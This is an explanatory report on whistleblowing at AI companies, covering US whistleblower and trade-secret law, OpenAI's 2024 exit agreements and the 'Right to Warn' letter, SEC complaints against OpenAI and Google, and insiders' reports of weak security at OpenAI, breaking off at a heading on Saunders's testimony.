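# Whistleblower Disclosures About AI Companies: The Cases, the Legal Protections and the Effects on Policy

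## What whistleblowing means at an AI company, and the general law that covers it

A whistleblower is a person with inside access to an organisation who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Since 2023, people inside or close to AI companies have disclosed weak security, unauthorised access to restricted models, dealings with China and doubts about unreleased systems. Some went to regulators or Congress, and others went to newspapers. The companies dispute many of the claims.

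The United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters, has no general whistleblower statute for private employers. The Department of Labor takes retaliation complaints under separate laws, including one for airline workers, several for people who report environmental violations, and another for staff of listed companies. States also have their own laws. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits or other punishment for a disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it, so a warning from someone at an AI company is protected only if it fits one of these laws.

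### Five routes

Legal protection depends about as much on who receives the information as on what it contains. Most concerns probably start as internal reports to a manager, a compliance office or a safety committee. California law protects many such reports. So does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law against corporate fraud, if the employer is a listed company. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, does not protect internal reports.

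A report to a regulator or to Congress has the strongest protection. All the whistleblower statutes described below cover at least some reports to government, and federal trade-secret law also protects such reports.

A source who talks to the press anonymously relies mainly on the journalist to keep their name secret. If the company identifies the source, the law usually gives little help. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) involved two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper about the company's internal controls. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients named in the statute, which do not include the press.

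Someone who has already left a company cannot be dismissed for a public resignation or an open letter, but their contracts still bind them. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the former employee to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public facts. Whistleblower statutes rarely help, because they do not list the general public as a recipient of protected disclosures. Going public can still put some commercial pressure on a company. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a late 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that companies fear their own staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

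The remaining route is a warning from a customer, a rival or a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that a developer lets examine its models or incidents). Customers and rivals are not whistleblowers in the strict sense, though an evaluator with deep access comes close. Employment law does little for any of them because they don't work for the company. A rival's warning may be true, but the rival also has commercial reasons to raise it, so it is worth seeking evidence from another source.

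### Why inside access matters

Outsiders can test a model once a company sells it, but they see much less of what happens before then. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, takes place in data centres closed to the public, and outsiders learn about it when the company chooses to announce something. The company may then use the model on its own code or research well before any release. Such a model is called restricted, meaning that its developer keeps it internal or opens it only to selected users. The developer also largely decides which of its safety-test results to publish, apart from those that some recent state laws require.

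Security failures are even harder to see. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Copying leaves the originals in place, so the product keeps working and customers notice nothing. Employees who read the access logs are best placed to discover the theft.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees see the risks of AI first. They advocate a stronger federal law, but their point holds whether or not one supports it. Insiders can still be wrong. A researcher on one team may not know what another team has already fixed, and a person who has just lost a job may have a grievance. This is why documents and independent checks matter, as does a channel through which someone with authority can investigate the claim.

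### The general rules, one by one

Under at-will employment, the rule in every state except Montana, an employer can normally dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason that no law forbids. A company can therefore fire a researcher for complaining that a launch is premature, unless a contract, a statute or a court-made exception prevents it. California has such an exception. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit by a worker who said that an oil company had fired him for refusing to join a price-fixing scheme. Later decisions limited these suits to firings that violate a public policy based on a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so the researcher would still have to point to a law.

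Even where a law applies, it is hard to establish why someone was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the discrimination, and the timing alone cannot establish which account is right.

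**California Labor Code section 1102.5** is probably the most useful of the general rules for AI staff, because many of them work in California. The text, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reported discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The employee can report to the police or another government agency, a superior, a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry. The report is covered even if making it is part of the employee's job, as it often is for safety and security staff. The section also bars company policies that would prevent these disclosures.

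A law firm's guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, explains that the section also prohibits employers from retaliating against workers because they believe the workers have disclosed something or are about to. According to a notice from CSUDH, a California State University campus, workers may also refuse to take part in illegal activity, and a court may order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages and civil penalties. Section 1102.6 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once the worker shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

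The law still has large gaps. The list of recipients does not include the press. The section applies to employees, which generally excludes independent contractors and outside evaluators. It also has an exception for employers who act against employees for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and much of what an insider at an AI company knows is arguably a trade secret. Most importantly, the section protects only workers who suspect a violation of some law.

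**The Sarbanes-Oxley Act** covers a narrower range of disclosures. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, handles retaliation complaints under the act. Its poster *Workers Have Rights Under SOX!* lists what workers may report: violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets; mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; and fraud against shareholders. They may report these to their employer, a federal enforcement agency, or members or committees of Congress. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to OSHA.

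The Act applies to companies with publicly traded securities, to others that must file reports with the SEC, and to their contractors, subcontractors and agents. Anthropic's staff came under it only with the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, had gone public in June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Two engineers with the same evidence of fraud could therefore have different rights because only one works for a listed company. An OpenAI employee might argue that the company is a contractor of a listed firm, but that argument seems weak if the complaint concerns OpenAI's own conduct.

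**The Dodd-Frank Act** offers more to those it covers. A worker can go straight to federal court and claim double back pay, and the SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to large penalties. But the Act defines a whistleblower narrowly, as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation.

The Supreme Court took that definition literally in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, an executive at a real-estate investment company, had told senior management that his supervisor was unlawfully removing internal controls. The company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC. Two lower courts let his Dodd-Frank claim proceed, but the Supreme Court reversed them on 21 February 2018. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), a note for Congress, explains that the Court rejected the broader reading, under which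 internal reports would count. Somers, supported by the US government, had argued that the narrow reading would gut the protection. Courthouse News quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's answer that courts may not dispense with Congress's condition that whistleblowers "tell the SEC".

Companies ask staff to raise problems internally first, but under the ruling, a worker who does so has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company dismisses them before they have gone to the SEC. Dodd-Frank does cover employees of private companies, since those companies can also defraud their investors. If an AI company told investors that its model weights were secure and knew that they weren't, an employee could report that to the SEC. The case would be about whether the company misled investors, even if the employee was worried about something else.

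**SEC Rule 21F-17** forbids any "person" to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). There is an exception for certain communications between lawyers and clients. The SEC has read the rule broadly, as in two settlements that the National Law Review describes. In one, an employer had made separation pay conditional on a statement that the worker had filed no complaint with any federal agency, and the SEC treated the mere request for such a statement as a violation. In the other, the SEC settled charges against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients, so the rule can also help people outside a company. Critics doubt that the SEC had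 the authority to write a rule for every "person", but the National Law Review reports that a federal court in New York rejected that argument.

The rule therefore applies to unlisted AI companies, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities. It does not help an employee whose NDA bars them from talking to a newspaper.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created an immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), that protects people from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law for two kinds of disclosure. The first is a disclosure made in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (Justia, *Exceptions to prohibitions*; GovInfo). The second is a court filing made under seal. A worker who sues over retaliation may also give the secret to their own lawyer and use it in the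 case under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information. An employer that doesn't cannot claim punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal Act.

An engineer could rely on this immunity from trade-secret liability to show a regulator internal security reports that reveal a violation. The immunity would not cover posting the same reports online, and the statute does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a system to obtain them. The immunity also does not by itself stop the employer from dismissing the engineer, who would need one of the other laws for that protection.

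### Danger that breaks no law

Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of a statute or rule, Sarbanes-Oxley requires a suspected fraud or breach of securities rules, and section 1833(b) requires a "suspected violation of law". Much of what worries AI researchers meets none of these conditions. A company might shorten its safety tests to meet a launch date, give a poorly understood model wide access to the company's systems, or guard its weights too weakly to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Each of these might be reckless, but none is illegal as such under federal law, because federal policy still relies mostly on voluntary safeguards and the proposals in Congress for mandatory ones have not become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, November 2026).

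Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, while the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet", as Sayidali and colleagues paraphrase it. An employee can sometimes get around this gap if the company has lied. For example, promising investors or customers a safety test and then skipping it may be fraud or a deceptive business practice. But this has the perverse result that a company faces less legal risk if it promises less.

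One argument for the legal test is that a court can compare conduct with the text of a statute, whereas competent people at the same company often disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Under a looser test, an employer might reasonably fear that every lost argument about risk would become a protected disclosure. Still, Congress has accepted a looser test before. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. State AI statutes such as California's SB 53 have begun to narrow the gap for private companies, and a federal bill would extend protection to reports of danger across the industry. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed that bill as still pending in November.

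### Export controls

Disclosures about China often involve export controls, which do make particular conduct illegal. These US rules require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them for commercial items, including those with military uses. An exporter first checks how the rules classify the item, then where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The answers determine whether the exporter needs a licence, can rely on an exception or can ship without either. Emails, conversations, video calls and downloads from the cloud can also be exports, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers. Wiblin notes that nobody designed these controls to deal with AI risk, although the White House can try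 to adapt them.

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. The BIS *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code, but not object code (the compiled form that a machine runs), to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled chip-making technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, it has exported that technology to China. According to BIS, the rule does not apply if the engineer is a naturalised citizen or a US permanent resident. Even a deemed export may need no licence if the technology is of a low-control class or qualifies for an exception, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports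 FAQs*. A BIS rule of January 2025 required licences for exports of the weights of some of the most advanced closed models, but in May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. The classification of the technology can decide whether section 1102.5 covers a California employee's report of an unlicensed export, because the section applies only if the employee had reasonable cause to think that the law required a licence.

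## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter, 2024

The first major dispute over whistleblowing at an AI company was about employment contracts. For years, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose their shares in the company if they refused. The promise was secret, so few people outside OpenAI knew of it until the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign.

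Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and said publicly that he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that donors make up part of the money he lost by refusing to sign the exit agreement. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he gave up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had refused because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He still wasn't completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

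On 17 May, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement public. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, had resigned earlier that week. People were asking why former staff said so little about the company, and the exit agreement, which Piper had seen, explained why.

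### How the terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested (became theirs) on a schedule set out in their contracts. Employees tend to regard vested equity like salary already in the bank. But OpenAI was a private company, so they could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell. OpenAI could therefore put pressure on someone who had left by threatening to take the units away or to keep the person from selling them.

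According to documents that Vox published on 22 May, an OpenAI separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past employment. OpenAI's came with a non-disparagement clause and an NDA that lasted for life, and even acknowledging the NDA was a breach of it.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that failing to sign "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers, in which it no longer threatened to cancel his equity but warned that he would be ineligible for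 future tender offers. That would have left him with equity he might never be able to sell. Under the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, OpenAI had full discretion over who could join those sales and could reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, but employers usually offer extra money for signing them. Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, which was pay for work they had already done. That equity could be worth millions of dollars and was often the larger part of what an employee expected to earn. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Those who signed could also lose their equity if they later breached the agreement, so they had a reason to keep quiet for as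 long as they held it.

It is unclear whether a court would have enforced the agreement. Under contract law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return, and OpenAI gave departing employees permission to keep equity that had already vested. An ex-employee could argue that this counted as nothing because the equity was already theirs. OpenAI could answer that its incorporation documents had made the equity conditional from the start. No court seems to have decided the question, and few people would risk millions of dollars to test it, especially with a week to choose a lawyer.

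The secrecy of the agreements did separate harm, because outsiders could not tell whether a former safety researcher's silence or praise about OpenAI reflected the person's opinion or a contractual duty. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that people who had signed secret non-disparagement agreements should not hold roles where others might read their silence as approval. Participants were less concerned about ordinary NDAs that cover specific technical information, and several had signed such agreements themselves.

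### The apology, and who knew

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on social media. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

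Vox's second article cast doubt on the claim that Altman had not known about the clauses. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the NDA. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge. The company did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress to former colleagues.

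Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading them closely, although the documents contained several passages on taking back equity or blocking its sale. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the letter he signed stated the condition plainly. In a court declaration in April 2025, reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the practice and how involved he was in it. The declaration was part of a brief that former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had seen the company from the inside, but by then he worked for Anthropic, one of its main competitors. His statement is an allegation and does not prove what Altman knew.

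OpenAI changed the terms within a week of the first article. It said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a memo to former staff seen by CNBC, it wrote that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce non-solicitation clauses, which typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues.

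Non-disparagement clauses stayed in force if they were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The people who had negotiated mutual clauses were presumably among the more senior. All former employees kept their ordinary confidentiality duties. On tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That statement covers someone who joins a competitor, but it is not a promise to someone who criticises OpenAI in public.

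simeon_c later wrote that the reporting had pushed OpenAI into returning Kokotajlo's vested units. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's. Both could be true if Kokotajlo believed he had forfeited the units but the company had never formally taken them. It seems clear that he expected a very large loss when he refused to sign.

### The open letter of June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement obligations. In it, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked the whole industry for broader protections for employees who raise concerns. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda,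 who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working for one of the companies. The four OpenAI employees evidently thought it was risky to sign by name, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished anyone for signing.

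The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments about them, and have no duty to tell the public. While that lasts, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and broad confidentiality agreements leave them with nobody to tell except the company itself. Nor, in their view, did whistleblower law fill the gap. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

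1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns about risk to those same recipients or to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
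4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle appears to respond directly to OpenAI's exit papers. It also covers the weakness that remained in OpenAI's correction, since barring a critic from a tender offer would interfere with a vested benefit even if the critic kept every unit. The word "verifiably" makes the second principle demanding. Employees who use an ordinary company hotline have to trust that nobody will trace the call, but under this principle they would need some way to check.

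The fourth principle is the controversial one. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected on social media that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that some of what frontier developers know is dangerous to publish. He also expected colleagues to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might go public later. The principle could therefore reduce the number of people who know about the risks it is meant to reveal.

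The signatories had anticipated part of this in the text of the principle. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. They claimed a freedom to go public only where a company has no such process. On this reading, a company that fears leaks can largely protect itself by setting up the process that the second principle describes.

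This seems a good answer to the charge that staff could disclose whatever they liked, but it leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose an employee warns the board that a model is unsafe, and the board investigates, hears other experts and launches the model anyway. The employee may feel that the process failed, while the board thinks it worked and the employee lost the argument. An independent body could perhaps rule on such cases, but the letter did not give it that job. The principle also goes well beyond federal trade-secret immunity, which does not cover public disclosures.

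The letter was also weak as whistleblowing because it disclosed no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed this point. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI, but outsiders had little evidence with which to test this judgement. The confidentiality duties that the signatories complained about may explain the lack of detail, but they also make it impossible to know how much the signatories had to disclose.

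The Decoder noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee. Neither measure met the letter's second principle, because the internal hotline did not reach a regulator or an outside expert body, and employees might hesitate to take a complaint about management to a committee that included Altman, the chief executive. Companies could also ignore the letter without legal consequence, which is one reason some insiders also turned to a regulator.

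### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers who had recently filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements with staff. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and reported it on 13 July, and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press. The full complaint and the names of those who filed it remain confidential, so nothing is known about what happened to the whistleblowers afterwards.

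The lawyers alleged at least four breaches of the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, Rule 21F-17. They appear in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm's press release:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
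- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves, in the lawyers' view, contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up compensation that Congress had created to encourage and support whistleblowers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes this as a waiver of any right to whistleblower awards.

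The consent requirement is the most striking of these, because employees would have had to tell OpenAI before reporting it. The waiver of whistleblower awards probably has the clearest precedent. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up such awards.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The second claim is true of the standard exit papers and might well count in the company's favour if the SEC were setting a penalty, but it does not address what the older agreements had forbidden. A general policy may not help employees much either if the contract they signed appears to override it.

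The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with an NDA, fine the company for all the improper ones, and make it correct the culture of secrecy it had created. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current staff about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. The May memo, at least in the parts CNBC quoted, dealt with equity and the freedom to criticise. Someone could have read it and still believed they needed permission to contact a federal agency.

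Grassley, a Republican from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade, followed up with OpenAI himself. His staff spoke to OpenAI's staff on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. In his letter to Altman of 1 August, Grassley (2024) also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners.

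Grassley asked OpenAI to say by 15 August whether it had removed the restrictive provisions, and to provide copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, whether the company had granted it, and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced over the same period, with the basis and outcome of each. The question about permission was clever because the lawyers had shown only that the requirement existed on paper. A list of requests and refusals would have been evidence that the requirement kept information from the government. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, since employees might have kept quiet rather than ask. Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers the following year.

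No SEC penalty or settlement over OpenAI's agreements appears to have become public by late 2026. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement. It may have investigated and found little, decided that the changes of May 2024 were enough, or never pursued the complaint. The SEC's public statements on AI have meanwhile focused on what companies tell investors. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) describes an interview of 30 October 2026 in which the agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that it was monitoring AI companies' corporate disclosures. The law firm links this monitoring to investors' worries about circular financing and the sustainability of AI spending.

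### A later complaint about Google

At least one other insider has since filed an SEC complaint against an AI developer, this one about what the company had told investors. A former Google employee filed it confidentially in August 2025, and the Washington Post reported it on 1 February 2026. According to the extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), the employee alleged that Google had broken its own policies by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage.

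The alleged help began in July 2024, when someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address sent a customer-support request to Google's cloud division. The sender wanted Google's Gemini model to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complainant described as a military contractor. According to the AI Incident Database, internal documents attached to the complaint indicated that Google staff made suggestions and ran tests. Google's published AI principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

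Google disputes the allegation, saying that the account spent very little on AI and that staff gave only standard help-desk guidance, according to AllMind AI's summary for investors, *Google accused of aiding IDF aerial footage analysis*. The summary adds that the complainant offered no concrete evidence of a link to operations in Gaza. The account's size also matters legally, because a false statement is generally securities fraud only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. The complainant could answer that investors care whether Google keeps its ethical promises, regardless of how much one customer pays. No SEC finding seems to be public. Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, so an employee who saw the same conduct today could not report it as a breach of them.

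## Reports of weak security at OpenAI, 2023–2024

In 2024 several insiders questioned how well OpenAI protected its technology from theft. Two anonymous sources revealed that a hacker had got into the company's internal messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher, said OpenAI had fired him partly because he warned the board about foreign spies. William Saunders, who had resigned, told the Senate under oath that hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its best models.

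### The intrusion of early 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of the intrusion only in July 2024, from a New York Times article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident.

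According to these sources, the hacker learned details about the design of OpenAI's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. If so, the hacker did not obtain the model weights. Someone who reads researchers' discussions can't run the model from them, but may learn which methods work and avoid many failed experiments.

The executives kept the incident private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no threat to national security, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. The company did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

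OpenAI's decision not to tell the public was probably lawful. State breach-notification laws mainly cover personal data, and a private company that loses technical secrets usually has no duty to announce it. The decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend, because hackers hide their identities and can sell what they take, and the FBI is better placed than a software company to trace them. OpenAI may well have been right about this hacker, but nobody outside the company could check.

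In OpenAI's defence, there was little evidence at the time that a stolen model would endanger anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. The alarmed OpenAI employees seem to have been thinking about later models. They feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that might eventually threaten national security, and some wondered how seriously OpenAI took the problem.

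OpenAI has confirmed the intrusion. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and shared it with the board. It is less certain what the hacker took, since no outside investigation appears to have become public. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also patched a separate flaw in an app around the same time by encrypting the conversations. That flaw concerned users' privacy and had no known connection with the hacker.

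### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 as an early member of Sutskever and Leike's superalignment team. That year he wrote an internal memo about the company's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets (the methods OpenAI used to build its models).

In June 2024, he described what followed to Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, and within days he learned that management was very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said its representative told him it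 was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

It is unclear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times took it to be the early 2023 intrusion, but OpenAI says it had dealt with that intrusion before he joined. By his own account, he was already working there when he wrote the memo, and the incident came afterwards. A footnote to Patel's transcript adds only that an item once linked there was the wrong one. There may have been a second incident that has never become public, or someone may have the dates wrong. If he meant a different incident, OpenAI's statement that it handled the early 2023 intrusion before he arrived does not answer his claim.

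### The dismissal and the disputed document

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information, a technology news site, that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear at the time what either man was accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document on the preparedness, safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at the company then. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still included a link to internal slides, but outsiders could not open it. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028.

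He answered that the date was hardly a secret, because OpenAI had announced the superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year planning horizon. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* makes the same point. The point seems good, though a public target for solving a research problem is not quite the same as an internal assumption about when AGI will arrive. Many companies also forbid staff to send internal planning documents outside the company, even mundane ones. Sharing the document could therefore have broken OpenAI's rules even if it did no harm.

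Aschenbrenner said that, besides the alleged leak, OpenAI accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received a document that was more than six months old. He said it also objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. By his account, a company lawyer asked about his views on security and government involvement, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and his actions in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Aschenbrenner was among the few employees who had not signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

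He says OpenAI told him that the alleged leak led to dismissal rather than just a warning because he had already been warned over the memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns contributed to his dismissal. Bourgeois said that the company appreciated them and that "this did not lead to his separation". NDTV cites a similar statement made to Business Insider about the concerns he had raised both internally and with the board. OpenAI also disputes many of his claims about its security.

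The two accounts could be closer than they look. OpenAI might say that it objected to Aschenbrenner going around management, not to the concerns he raised. Patel suggested a similar defence but found it odd to treat the board almost as an outsider. The board's job was to oversee the managers, and it could hardly do that if employees needed the managers' approval to write to it.

No public document shows who is right. If the case had gone to court under California's section 1102.5, what OpenAI allegedly told Aschenbrenner would have been strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. But the statute probably did not cover the memo, because weak security is usually not illegal.

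Aschenbrenner left without signing the exit agreement and gave up equity that he valued at close to a million dollars. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the arrival of AGI and competition with China, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025). He therefore has a commercial interest in being known as an insider with foresight, although he wrote the memo well before the fund existed.

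Some of his former colleagues admired his drive, and others found him abrasive. Two people told Goldman that at a holiday party they had heard him tell the head of Scale AI, a data company, how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the head of Scale AI both deny it, and the alleged remark played no part in the dismissal. If he did make the remark, it would be embarrassing for someone who accused his employer of being careless with secrets, but it would have no bearing on whether the memo was right.

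### Saunders's testimony

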